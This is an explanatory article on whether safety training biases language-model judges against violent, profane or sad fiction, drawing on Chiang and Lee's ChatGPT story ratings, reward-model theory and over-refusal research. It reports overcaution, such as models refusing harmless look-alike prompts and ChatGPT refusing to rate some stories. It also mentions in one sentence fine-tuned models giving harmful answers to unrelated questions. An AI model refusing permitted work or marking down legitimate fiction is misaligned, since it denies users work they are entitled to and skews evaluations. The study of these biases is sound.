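# Safety fine-tuning as a source of bias in language models' ratings of violent, profane and other sensitive text

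## What a model judge is and when a low rating is a bias

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT tended to give violent or impolite stories low marks for enjoyment. They thought this was probably because ChatGPT had been trained to give safe and harmless replies.

Companies train chat models to avoid harmful, offensive or impolite output. Researchers and developers use the same models to rate text that people or other models have written. Chiang and Lee guessed that the training also affects these ratings, an effect called spillover here. A low rating for a violent story does not prove spillover, because an accurate rater might give the same rating.

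### How a judge arrives at a score

A model judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares texts, a practice the research literature calls LLM-as-a-judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the text to rate, and C is the context, which usually means the instructions and sometimes a few examples. The ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, P is the model's probability distribution over continuations, and E is the resulting evaluation. The model produces this evaluation by continuing the prompt piece by piece, as it does in any conversation, so the effects of training on its ordinary answers could in principle affect its evaluations too.

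Chiang and Lee's prompt, for example, began with an instruction to rate a story fragment, followed by the fragment, a question such as "How enjoyable do you find the story fragment?" and a scale from 1 to 5. The models replied in free sentences. For most of the models, Chiang and Lee used a few rules to delete phrases like "out of 5" and take the first remaining number as the score, but they read ChatGPT's replies themselves. Gu and colleagues warn that such rules are brittle, since an unusual phrasing can produce a wrong number without an error message.

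A judge can also choose between texts instead of scoring one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints typical prompts for both formats. With the single-score prompt, the judge gives its reasoning and then a mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Written criteria like these make up the judge's rubric. With the pairwise prompt, the judge chooses the better of two answers.

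Scores given to one answer at a time are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each, and its scores tied in 67% of the comparisons between answers. Picking the top-scored answer captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect picking would have achieved over random choice. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, direct comparison raised that share from 21.1% to 61.2%. For sensitive content, a slight deduction for violence may be lost to rounding on a five-point scale, whereas a slight preference for the tamer text can decide every close direct comparison.

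Reward models also rate answers. They learn from human preferences to give each answer a single number, usually without an explanation. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the user of a prompted judge supplies the criteria in the prompt, while a reward model's criteria come from its training data. An evaluator can tell a prompted judge to disregard violence, although the instruction may not work. Evaluators usually can't give a reward model such an instruction.

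### Where the scores go

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, sort the uses of judges into measuring how well models perform, improving models, and producing or labelling data. Developers consult benchmarks that use judges' scores when choosing a model to adopt. In "best-of-N" selection, a system generates several answers and keeps the one the judge ranks highest. Judges' verdicts also serve as training labels for the next model.

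An unwarranted deduction for violence would do different harm depending on how the rating is used. In a creative writing benchmark, it would lower the score of a model that writes good crime fiction. In best-of-N selection, it would favour the tamer draft. In training data, the next model would learn it, and Gu and colleagues warn that large-scale labelling by judges can amplify biases the models already have.

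Model judges are also particularly appealing for rating sensitive text. Chiang and Lee count it as an advantage that people don't have to read violent, sexual or hateful material to rate it, and Chehbouni and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of model judges, agree.

### Four kinds of training

Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text until it can predict how text continues. The model gets most of its knowledge of language from this stage, but no rules about which content is acceptable in an answer.

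Instruction tuning trains a language model further on examples of tasks with suitable responses, so that it carries out a request instead of just continuing the text. T0 and FLAN, two early examples that Chiang and Lee mention, were trained on a mixture of many tasks. Prompted judging depends on this ability, because the user describes the rating task in words and the model attempts it without having been trained to rate text.

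Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to avoid harmful, offensive or impolite output. For example, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trained three pre-trained models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, each on 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails and 16,000 ordinary prompts to keep the model useful.

Developers often use human preferences to make a chat model both helpful and safe. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, and the developer then adjusts the chat model so that its answers earn higher scores while it stays close to the original model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) distinguish it from two related methods. Direct preference optimization trains the chat model on the chosen and rejected answers without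 a separate reward model, and Constitutional AI uses principles that people write and a model applies. If the annotators or principles favour milder answers, any of these methods will push the model towards mildness.

All of this training aims at the model's own answers, and so do the published rules behind it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented a first draft of how the company wants its models to behave. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the draft as saying that the assistant should not serve content unfit for a professional setting, which may include "erotica, extreme gore, slurs, and unsolicited profanity". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the February 2025 revision as allowing erotica and gore in appropriate contexts, and as letting the model transform such material when a user supplies it.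 Both versions are later than the ChatGPT that Chiang and Lee tested, but they show that the rules restrict what the model produces. A rating of 4 out of 5 for someone else's gory story contains no gore, so a rule about serving gore gives no reason to lower it.

### Bias against a stated standard

A model judge may rate the same story 2, 4 and 3 on three runs, or it may consistently rate gory stories a point lower than readers do. Chehbouni and colleagues, using terms from measurement theory in the social sciences, call the first problem random error and the second systematic error, or bias. Averaging ratings over repeated runs reduces random error but doesn't change the bias.

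A judge's ratings can only be systematically wrong relative to a correct value, which usually comes from people. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) treats agreement with human judgement as a central requirement and notes that even the best judges systematically deviate from it. But the human standard can be vague. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that used SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, to test judges on fluency. One paper gave the judge no definition of fluency and another made up its own. The original annotators had rated five summaries side by side on a five-point scale, while the judges rated them one at a time or in pairs, on scales that went as high as 100. Differences between the judges' ratings and the human ones may therefore come from the change in task.

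Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that model judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they mix up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Violent content in a text could therefore affect its score for grammar.

The content penalty is how much more a model judge lowers a rating for violent, profane or otherwise sensitive content than the chosen human standard does. If a graphic fight lowers the judge's rating of a story by 1.5 points, and the readers whose opinion the rating should predict take off 0.5 points for the same fight, the content penalty is 1 point. If those readers also take off 1.5 points, the penalty is zero, however low the rating. The penalty also excludes a judge's general severity. Chiang and Lee found that ChatGPT tended to give lower ratings than their human raters, so some of the difference between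 its rating of a violent story and a person's may have nothing to do with violence.

### Three questions behind one number

Which standard applies depends on what the user wants to know, and a "2 out of 5" looks the same whatever that was.

When a user wants a text rated by a rubric, the standard is the rating competent people would give using the same rubric. Violence matters only if the rubric mentions it. If the rubric covers only grammar and structure, a text shouldn't lose points for depicting a murder.

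The user may instead want to know how much certain readers would enjoy the text. The model's rating is then a forecast, and it is right if it matches those readers' own ratings, the human baseline. Violence should affect the forecast exactly as much as it affects those readers' ratings, which may be a lot or not at all, depending on the audience.

One can also ask a model how much it "enjoys" a text. No outside standard exists for judging the answer. Chiang and Lee call it controversial whether AI models have emotions at all. Polling readers can neither confirm nor refute a low rating of this kind, but the rating can still mislead anyone who takes it as a prediction of how much readers will enjoy the text.

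Chiang and Lee's enjoyment question shows how easily a rater's own reaction can be mixed up with a rubric score. "How enjoyable do you find the story fragment?" is literally a question about the rater. ChatGPT sometimes replied that it was an AI and could not experience enjoyment, and the researchers regenerated the reply until it gave a number. The English teachers who rated the same stories interpreted the question in different ways. Some tried to keep their personal preferences out of the rating, which brings it closer to a rubric score. One asked herself whether she had personally enjoyed the piece, given how much sense it made and whether it had flair, humour or an engaging plot. Ulurmak and Kurban advise researchers who use benchmarks to state the intended interpretation of a score, and the population it concerns, before they interpret a difference, and this advice applies equally to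 story ratings.

### One violent story

One of the human-written story fragments in Chiang and Lee's study follows a sniper looking through his scope into hotel windows. He sees a couple having violent sex and an old man watching a younger woman strip, then finds the red-haired man he has tracked for two weeks. The text stops soon afterwards because Chiang and Lee cut every story to under 150 words.

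ChatGPT gave the fragment 1 out of 5 for enjoyment. It cited the lack of a clear plot and character development, grammatical errors, and "disturbing and graphic content such as violence and prostitution", which it said might make some readers uncomfortable. Two of the three teachers who reviewed the rating agreed with it, and one of these two objected to both the graphic content and the way the story portrayed people by their weight and gender. The third disagreed because the story had held their attention by leaving open whom the sniper was after and why.

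The 1 is right as a prediction of how readers like the two teachers who agreed would rate the fragment, but too low for readers like the third teacher. It also looks too low as a rating of craft, since ChatGPT itself had given the fragment 3 for grammar and 2 for how well its sentences fit together. If the 1 reflects the model's own enjoyment, nobody can check it.

The teachers' agreement is weak support for ChatGPT's score, because they saw the score and the reasons for it before they gave their view, and they believed another teacher had written them. ChatGPT's explanation also does not show how much the violence lowered the score, because it lists several faults together. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that research on judges' explanations has not checked whether the explanations reflect how the judge reached its score. To isolate the effect of the violence, an evaluator would need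 to compare the fragment with a version that is identical except for the violence.

### Reasons to want a low score

Some developers will want violent stories to score badly. A judge that marks down the sniper fragment is useful to a company that offers bedtime stories, however gripping a thriller reader finds the fragment. The company's standard is suitability for young children, and a low rating by that standard need not include a content penalty. The same judge becomes a problem when someone uses it for a crime-fiction site, or when the company wants to know whether a rejected story was unsuitable or just badly written, because a single score doesn't distinguish the two.

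Adult audiences may also like violence less than producers assume. *The Role of Graphic and Sanitized Violence in the Enjoyment of Television* (Weaver and Wilson, 2009) tested graphic, sanitized and nonviolent edits of five television programmes on over 400 participants, each randomly assigned to one of the 15 versions. After controlling for how much action viewers perceived, the study found that they enjoyed the nonviolent versions significantly more than the violent ones. This held regardless of viewers' sex, aggressiveness or appetite for strong sensations.

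Weaver (2006) pooled earlier research in *Reconceptualizing Attraction to Media Violence* and found that violence lowered enjoyment but did not affect what people chose to watch. In a later experiment with 191 students, reported in Pacific Standard's *Television Violence Enticing, But Not Satisfying*, descriptions of violent scenes attracted the students, but they enjoyed the programmes more without those scenes.

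This evidence concerns television, and prose may differ. The control for action also matters, because cutting a fight from a drama normally removes some of the excitement as well as the violence. Individual studies before Weaver's had found that violence increased attraction, decreased it or made no difference. Still, a judge that predicts a general audience's enjoyment should probably lower its rating for graphic violence, so a low score is not necessarily a bias. The right deduction depends on which behaviour the judge is predicting. If Weaver's finding carries over to books, a shop predicting which thriller customers will pick up should deduct nothing for violence, but a reviewer predicting how much they will enjoy it should lower the score.

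## How training for safe output could change ratings of other text

The idea that safety fine-tuning produces a content penalty is still a theory. Most of the relevant experiments measured refusals or reward model scores, so the claim that this training also lowers a language model's rating of a violent story is an inference from those results.

### One score from two kinds of comparison

The standard reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one item beats another in a comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by giving each answer a strength p above zero, so that answer a beats answer b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). If r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

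P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If two answers have the same reward model score, r, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A 1-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95%.

To make a reward model, developers add a small output layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of a text into one number, the text's score. Developers then adjust the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The calculation uses only the difference between the two scores, so it leaves out the annotators' reasons for choosing.

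Those reasons can differ within one dataset. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. A model trained on both isn't given the criterion used for each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context. They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks each answer by its Borda count, which is its average probability of being preferred to the alternatives across all the mixed comparisons.

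### The assistant's threat and the villain's threat

Suppose a reward model learns from 100 comparisons (the numbers are invented). In 80 of them, one answer has the assistant telling the user "I will find you and break your fingers" and the other is the same without the threat. Annotators choose the threatening answer 5% of the time. In the remaining 20, the user has asked for a scene with a debt collector. The collector makes the same threat in one draft and firmly asks for the money in the other. Annotators choose the threatening draft 70% of the time.

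A crude reward model that detects threats but not who makes them has only one parameter to learn, the amount w that a threat adds to the score. The threatening version won 4 + 14 = 18 of the 100 comparisons, so the best fit is σ(w) = 0.18, which gives w = ln(0.18 / 0.82) ≈ −1.5.

| Who makes the threat | Comparisons | Threatening version wins | Effect on the score if the model separates speakers | Effect if it does not |
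|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 80 | 5% | −2.9 | −1.5 |
| The villain | 20 | 70% | +0.8 | −1.5 |

The crude model predicts that people will prefer the threatening scene 18% of the time, but they actually prefer it 70% of the time. Even if the threatening draft is a full point better in every other respect, the model gives it only a 37% chance of being preferred. Adding more fiction to the training data reduces the deduction slowly. The deduction is still 0.5 when there are equal numbers of the two kinds of comparison, and it disappears only when about 69 of the 100 comparisons come from fiction.

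Real reward models take the whole text as input and can learn to recognize when a villain is speaking. Whether they do depends on how much that distinction helps predict the preferences in the training data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general risk that, if many of the preferred answers are polite, Bradley–Terry training may give politeness more weight everywhere, including where it is irrelevant.

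Even a model that always recognised villains would have trouble with hidden context. Suppose half of the annotators are asked to pick the more helpful of the two debt-collector drafts, and 70% of them pick the threat. The other half are asked to pick the more harmless draft, and 10% of them pick the threat. The threatening draft wins 40% of the time overall, and the best-fitting deduction for the threat is 0.4 points. Both groups saw the same texts, so more data or closer reading wouldn't help.

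Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one model on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chat model into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the combined model agreed with annotators about which answer was more helpful 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. The combined model's single score was therefore a compromise between the two aims, though the test did not include fiction.

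Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found a larger drop in accuracy on harmless requests with risky wording. They trained 54 small reward models on the same dataset. A good reward model should score an answer to such a request above a refusal. The helpfulness-only models did so in 91.36% of cases, the mixed models in 63.91% and the harmlessness-only models in 5.76%. The last figure may have little to do with wording. The harmlessness-only models also preferred the refusal in 98.67% of the cases where refusing was right, so they may simply have learned to prefer refusals.

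Tanwar and Atanasova also found that about half of the neurons most active for helpfulness and for harmlessness were the same, compared with 30% expected by chance. They copied the activity of these shared neurons into the mixed models, once from a helpfulness-only model and once from a harmlessness-only model. The two sources tended to shift accuracy on safety tests in opposite directions. If larger models are similar, the effects of training against harm are not confined to a separate part of the network that could stay inactive while the model rates a story.

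### Sensitive words become cues

If a reward model deducts points for threats, a chat model trained on its scores becomes less likely to write threats and more likely to reply guardedly when a prompt contains threatening words. If a user then asks the model to rate a story with a threatening villain, the villain's words make a guarded or disapproving response more likely, which could mean a low rating.

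Research on refusals supports the part of this argument about words. *XSTest* (2023), which presents a set of test prompts full of alarming words, attributes needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to the words themselves. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, produced the problem on purpose. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of harmful training requests. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open it "legally and securely". A version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.63% of these harmless requests before safety training and 71.37% afterward, although the training objective gave harmless examples four times the weight of harmful ones. The trained model refused 45.38% of looser rewordings that kept only the general idea.

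Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain mathematically how refusals spread from one prompt to another. Training a model to refuse prompt x raises the probability that it refuses another prompt x′ roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which measures how strongly a parameter change made for one prompt affects the output for the other. "How to kill a python process" is a question about stopping a computer program, but it shares vocabulary with violent requests. Such prompts stayed close to truly toxic ones on this measure throughout training. Lu and colleagues attribute this similarity to pre-training, and argue that it causes safety training on toxic prompts to make the model refuse similar harmless ones too.

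The obvious remedy, adding harmless look-alikes with helpful answers to the training data, may not be enough. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the parameter changes that teach the model to refuse harmful prompts are more similar to those that would teach it to refuse the look-alikes than to those that teach it to answer them. If this difference is large enough, each small training step on harmful prompts raises the probability of refusing a look-alike relative to answering it, even though every label in the data is correct.

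None of these experiments asked for ratings, and a chat model could learn to refuse too much and still rate violent stories fairly. The argument for bias needs fewer steps when the reward model itself rates the stories, because any penalty it has learned for threats directly lowers the score.

### The assistant character stays on while the model judges

Safety fine-tuning trains a model to answer as a polite assistant who avoids cruelty. The model may still answer as that assistant when asked to rate a story. If so, its answer to "How enjoyable do you find the story fragment?" will reflect the assistant's dislike of cruelty. ChatGPT objected to Chiang and Lee that an AI cannot experience enjoyment, which suggests that it was still answering as the assistant during rating.

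Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on other tasks. *The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code later gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A trained distaste for violence could similarly spread to a model's ratings of violent text, but that research didn't cover ratings.

An evaluator could test whether a model's low ratings come from word cues or from a persistent assistant character by comparing two kinds of text. The sentence "He rowed her out to the middle of the lake and came back alone" contains no alarming words, but a gentle assistant would dislike what it implies, so the model should penalize it if the assistant character persists during rating. A comic scene in which an actor "dies" on stage and "murders" a song contains alarming words but nothing such an assistant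 would dislike, so the model should penalize it if it is responding to word cues.

### A safety criterion leaks into the other criteria

Even if a rubric asks only for marks for grammar, style and enjoyment, and not safety, a judge's bad overall impression of a violent text could affect every mark. Psychologists call this a halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes it as the influence of an overall evaluation on ratings of individual attributes, even when there is enough evidence that they are independent. For example, suppose a judge's enjoyment score is based 80% on enjoyment and 20% on suitability. A thriller that deserves 4 for enjoyment and 1 for suitability would then get 3.4 for enjoyment.

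*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that model judges tend to give similar scores across criteria even when a text is objectively weaker on some of them. The effect is most evident with rubrics that score several criteria, such as those for creative writing. Scoring each criterion independently can reduce the problem.

Human raters also let their view of one criterion affect their marks on others, possibly more than language models do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how closely the separate marks for an essay moved together. For one set of essays, the figure was 0.19 for the median model judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. For another set, it was 0.37 for the median judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. Leakage between criteria therefore adds to the content penalty only if a judge reacts more negatively to violence than readers do, or if that reaction affects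 its other marks more.

A criterion other than safety may also be what influences a judge's other ratings. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked judges for an overall preference and for preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores. But the safety scores were nearly identical for most of the models evaluated, so they couldn't account for differences in the other scores. The result could be different for texts that vary sharply in violence.

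### The judge declines to rate

A prompted judge may refuse to rate a violent story. The refusal experiments are the most relevant evidence, since they show that models can refuse harmless requests, but their prompts didn't ask for ratings. Reward models always return a number, so they don't have this problem.

When a judge model refuses to rate some texts, the average depends on how the evaluator handles the refusals. If the model gives six of ten violent stories a 3 and refuses to rate the four most graphic, the average is 3.0 if the evaluator leaves out the refusals and 2.2 if each counts as a 1. If human readers would have given the six stories a 3 and the four graphic ones a 5, their average would be 3.8, so both of the evaluator's averages are too low. If they would have given the graphic stories less than a 3, leaving those stories out makes the average too high. An evaluator can also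 repeat the request until the model gives a score, but that score then comes from an unusually compliant reply.

### Explanations that don't involve safety training

A model may have learned a bias against violent stories before any safety training, since pre-training text includes reviews that criticize gore and a lot of fiction in which kindness is rewarded. Rigby and colleagues make a similar argument about a related finding on writing. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading chat models play 800 fictional characters, and a language model scored how well each performance fitted the character. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters (3.14) and selfish but not villainous ones (2.71). Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but they compared finished chat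 models, which differ in many other ways.

Rigby and colleagues suggest that the weak villains reflect the dominance of kindly stories in human writing. They don't test this, and they concede that preference training changes a model so much that it is hard to trace its behaviour back to pre-training text. The results of writing experiments are also mixed. In 24 sessions with one Gemini model, Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, found unrequested moralising in 8% of the sessions on sensitive topics, such as serial killers, and 42% of those on harmless topics. Villain portrayal and moralising both concern what a model writes, and a model that portrays villains poorly could still recognise a well-written one.

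A judge that rates all stories harshly can also seem to penalize violent content if an evaluator tests it only on violent stories, because the evaluator can't see that the judge marks mild stories down just as much.

Violent stories in a sample may also be worse than the nonviolent ones and deserve their lower ratings. Amateur writers may use gore to cover a thin plot, or a dataset's violent stories may come from a website with little editing. Matched pairs address this by comparing violent and nonviolent versions of a story with the same plot and prose, though removing the murder from a murder mystery usually damages the plot.

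Readers may also dislike the violence as much as the judge does, as Weaver and Wilson's work on television suggests some audiences might.

Several of these explanations can be true together, but they predict different results. Comparing a model before and after safety training is hard because a model fresh from pre-training often can't follow a rating prompt. A cleaner comparison is between two copies of the same instruction-tuned model, only one of which has had safety training. The entries below are deduced from each explanation and are not measured results.

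| Explanation of the low rating | Does it appear before safety training? | Does it reach grammar scores? | Does it yield to instructions? | Do people share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive words act as cues | Weakly at most | Yes, since the words are present whatever the criterion | Only partly | No |
| The assistant character persists | No | A little, with enjoyment hit hardest | Yes, if the model can rate as a different reader | No |
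| A safety criterion leaks | Weakly at most | Yes | Yes, if the judge scores each criterion separately | Partly, because people mix criteria too |
| The judge declines to rate | Rarely | Yes, as missing scores | Partly | No |
| Taste from pre-training text | Yes | Possibly | Partly | Some do, including many who wrote that text |
| General harshness | Possibly | Yes, for mild stories as well | Not to an instruction to disregard violence | No |
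| Real differences in quality | Yes, if the model can already judge quality | Yes, where the grammar is worse | No | Yes |
| Readers share the dislike | Yes, if the model can already predict readers | No | Yes, when the instructions name a different audience | Yes |

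## Ratings of fiction

Chiang and Lee made their remark about violent and impolite stories while studying whether language models could stand in for people who rate writing. They published average ratings from three people and four models, so readers can check how much of the remark the ratings support.

### Four hundred stories

The stories came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a short prompt and others reply with stories. Chiang and Lee drew 200 prompts at random and took one human-written story for each. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on other stories from the forum and had it write a second story for each prompt. Earlier research had found that English teachers clearly prefer human stories to GPT-2's, so a competent judge should score the human set higher.

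Three English teachers rated all 400 stories from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesiveness (how well the sentences fit together), likability (how enjoyable the story is) and relevance to the prompt. Four language models did the same: the instruction-tuned T0, OpenAI's text-curie-001 and stronger text-davinci-003, and their conversational successor ChatGPT (the versions of 15 December 2022 and 9 January 2023). The first three models answered each question three times. ChatGPT answered each question only once, because OpenAI limited the number of queries and offered it only through a public website where users couldn't change the sampling settings.

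In each cell below, the first number is the average for the human-written stories and the second is the average for GPT-2's.

| Rater | Grammar | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.29 / 3.19 | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.35 / 2.38 |
| T0 | 2.55 / 2.44 | 2.98 / 3.02 | 3.18 / 3.00 | 2.93 / 2.82 |
| text-curie-001 | 3.19 / 3.23 | 2.82 / 2.82 | 2.85 / 2.86 | 3.06 / 3.01 |
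| text-davinci-003 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 4.40 / 4.02 |
| ChatGPT | 3.83 / 2.98 | 3.55 / 2.48 | 2.44 / 1.59 | 3.29 / 2.02 |
| ChatGPT minus teachers | +0.07 / −0.58 | −0.74 / −0.71 | −1.34 / −1.00 | −0.06 / −0.36 |

Text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and the teachers all scored the human-written stories higher on every attribute. T0 and text-curie-001 showed no clear preference. Chiang and Lee concluded that the better models could rate stories much as experts do.

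### ChatGPT's low marks for likability

On the human-written stories, ChatGPT's ratings nearly matched the teachers' for grammar and relevance but were 1.34 points lower for likability and 0.74 points lower for cohesiveness. A bias against unpleasant content could explain the gap in likability but not the one in cohesiveness, because violence in a story doesn't affect how well its sentences fit together. ChatGPT also rated GPT-2's stories lower than the teachers did on all four attributes. Some of the gap in likability is therefore probably due to ChatGPT being a harsher rater in general.

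The size of the gap also limits how much of it violence can explain. If ChatGPT agreed with the teachers on every peaceful story and rated every violent one 2 points lower than they did, 67% of the stories would have to be violent to produce the average gap of 1.34 points. If it rated violent stories only 1 point lower, the average gap would be at most 1 point, even if every story were violent. The share of violent stories in the sample is unknown, but two-thirds would be a lot even for a forum where dark prompts are popular.

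Besides the sniper fragment, the teachers reviewed ChatGPT's ratings of three other stories, two of which it marked down for other reasons. In a GPT-2 story, a dead narrator keeps walking and wonders whether anyone cared. ChatGPT gave it 4 for grammar and 5 for both cohesiveness and relevance, but only 2 for enjoyment, citing its sombre tone and its themes of isolation and loneliness. Two of the three teachers thought 2 was too low, and one of them praised the story's honesty about death. In a human-written story, a character holds a small black box that contains the secret to the universe, and nothing grim happens. ChatGPT gave it 3 for enjoyment, partly because of its abrupt ending, which may have resulted from the researchers shortening the stories. All three teachers liked the story and disagreed with the 3.

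Four stories can't establish a pattern, but the one with the dead narrator suggests that ChatGPT may have penalized sadness as well as violence. In their discussion of limitations, Chiang and Lee warn that a model trained to be safe may come to prefer writing upbeat responses, and they report seeing this throughout their work with ChatGPT. If that preference also affects ratings, a test that uses only gory stories would miss part of the bias.

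Comparing ChatGPT with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of safety training either. Text-davinci-003 gave the human stories an average of 3.99 for likability, slightly more than the teachers did, and ChatGPT's average was 1.55 points lower. According to Chiang and Lee, OpenAI had trained both models with human feedback, so that kind of training doesn't always make a judge severe. But ChatGPT had further training for conversation, and its relevance ratings were also lower, by 1.11 points. ChatGPT was closer to the teachers on relevance, so much of that gap comes from text-davinci-003's leniency.

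### No count of violent stories

The remark about violent and impolite stories is one sentence in a list of Chiang and Lee's observations from using ChatGPT. They don't define "violent" or "impolite", count the stories of either kind, or give ChatGPT's and the teachers' average ratings for those stories, so readers can't calculate a content penalty from the published figures.

A story-by-story comparison would be more informative, but Chiang and Lee made one only for text-davinci-003. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two raters rank all the stories in the same order, about 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For the likability of the human-written stories, τ was 0.19 between text-davinci-003 and the teachers' average, and it averaged 0.09 between pairs of teachers. All three teachers gave the same likability rating to only 9.5% of these stories.

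With so little agreement, the teachers' average for a single violent story is a poor guide to how readers in general would rate it. Their likability marks had a standard deviation of 1.10, so if the three teachers' errors were independent, an average of three marks would typically be off by about 0.6 points. The average across 40 violent stories would typically be off by about 0.1. A group average could therefore be useful, as long as the teachers' shared tastes resemble those of the intended readers.

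Even the overall human average depended on how the researchers collected the ratings. The original teachers rated all of GPT-2's stories first and then all the human ones. After reviewers questioned this order, Chiang and Lee hired three other teachers to rate the same stories in random order. The average likability rating fell from 3.78 to 3.46 for the human stories and rose from 2.59 to 2.89 for GPT-2's. ChatGPT rated the human stories 1.02 points lower than the second group did, compared with 1.34 points lower than the first. Changing the teachers and the order moved this gap by about a third of a point, which could easily be as large as a penalty for sensitive content.

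Relying on one ChatGPT answer per question is a smaller problem. It makes the sniper fragment's rating of 1 less reliable but hardly affects an average over 200 stories.

Chiang and Lee don't report how often they had to regenerate ChatGPT's replies about enjoyment, or for which stories. If they did so more often for violent stories, the ratings of those stories may differ from ChatGPT's usual answers.

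ChatGPT also refused to answer questions about two stories and three news titles from another part of the study, citing violations of OpenAI's content policy. Chiang and Lee found that these texts contained discrimination against protected groups or sexual or violent descriptions, and left them out of ChatGPT's averages. Even if both stories were human-written and each counted as a 1, the average likability rating would fall only from 2.44 to about 2.43. But the same two stories would have ten times as much influence on an average of 20 violent stories.

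### Comparing two systems with the same judge

Chiang and Lee didn't consider ChatGPT's severity a serious problem. They argued that the absolute numbers reflect the evaluator's "bias or belief", and that comparisons between systems remain meaningful if the same evaluator rates all of them. This is true if the evaluator is equally severe toward all text, but not if it lowers its ratings for particular kinds of content.

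Let q be the average rating that readers would give a system's stories, h the judge's general harshness, p its content penalty for a violent story, and v the share of the system's stories that are violent. The judge's average is then q − h − pv. The difference between systems A and B is

(q_A − q_B) − p(v_A − v_B).

The harshness h disappears, as Chiang and Lee expected, but the content penalty disappears only if the two systems write the same proportion of violent stories.

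As an invented example, suppose the judge takes 0.8 points off violent stories and readers don't, and that 40% of system A's stories are violent but only 10% of system B's are. The penalty lowers A's average by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 points and B's by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which puts A at a 0.24-point disadvantage. If readers would rate A's stories 3.6 and B's 3.5, and the judge also rates all stories one point lower than readers do, A gets 3.6 − 1 − 0.32 = 2.28 and B gets 3.5 − 1 − 0.08 = 2.42, so the judge ranks the worse system first. Rating more stories would measure the 0.24-point disadvantage more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

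A difference of 0.24 can easily decide a comparison. Chiang and Lee reported that text-davinci-003 rated the human stories only 0.15 points more likable than GPT-2's, and that this difference was statistically significant.

Their main finding about ChatGPT, that it rated the human stories 0.85 points more likable than GPT-2's, is less likely to be a result of this bias. If the penalty for violence were 0.8 points, a difference in violence could explain at most 0.8 points of the gap, and only if every GPT-2 story were violent and no human story were. The real difference in violence was probably much smaller, because both sets were written from the same prompts and GPT-2 had been trained on text from the same forum.

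The likability ratings in the table do fit a content penalty. The teachers preferred the human stories by 1.19 points for likability, 0.34 more than ChatGPT did, while on the other attributes ChatGPT's preference was about as large as the teachers' or larger. A penalty would shrink ChatGPT's preference in this way if the human stories were more violent than GPT-2's. But with p = 0.8, violent stories would have to be about 43 percentage points more common in the human set to produce the gap. A simpler explanation is that no mark can go below 1. ChatGPT gave GPT-2's stories an average of 1.59, so they had little room to lose as many points as the human stories did.

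### LitBench and the votes of Reddit readers

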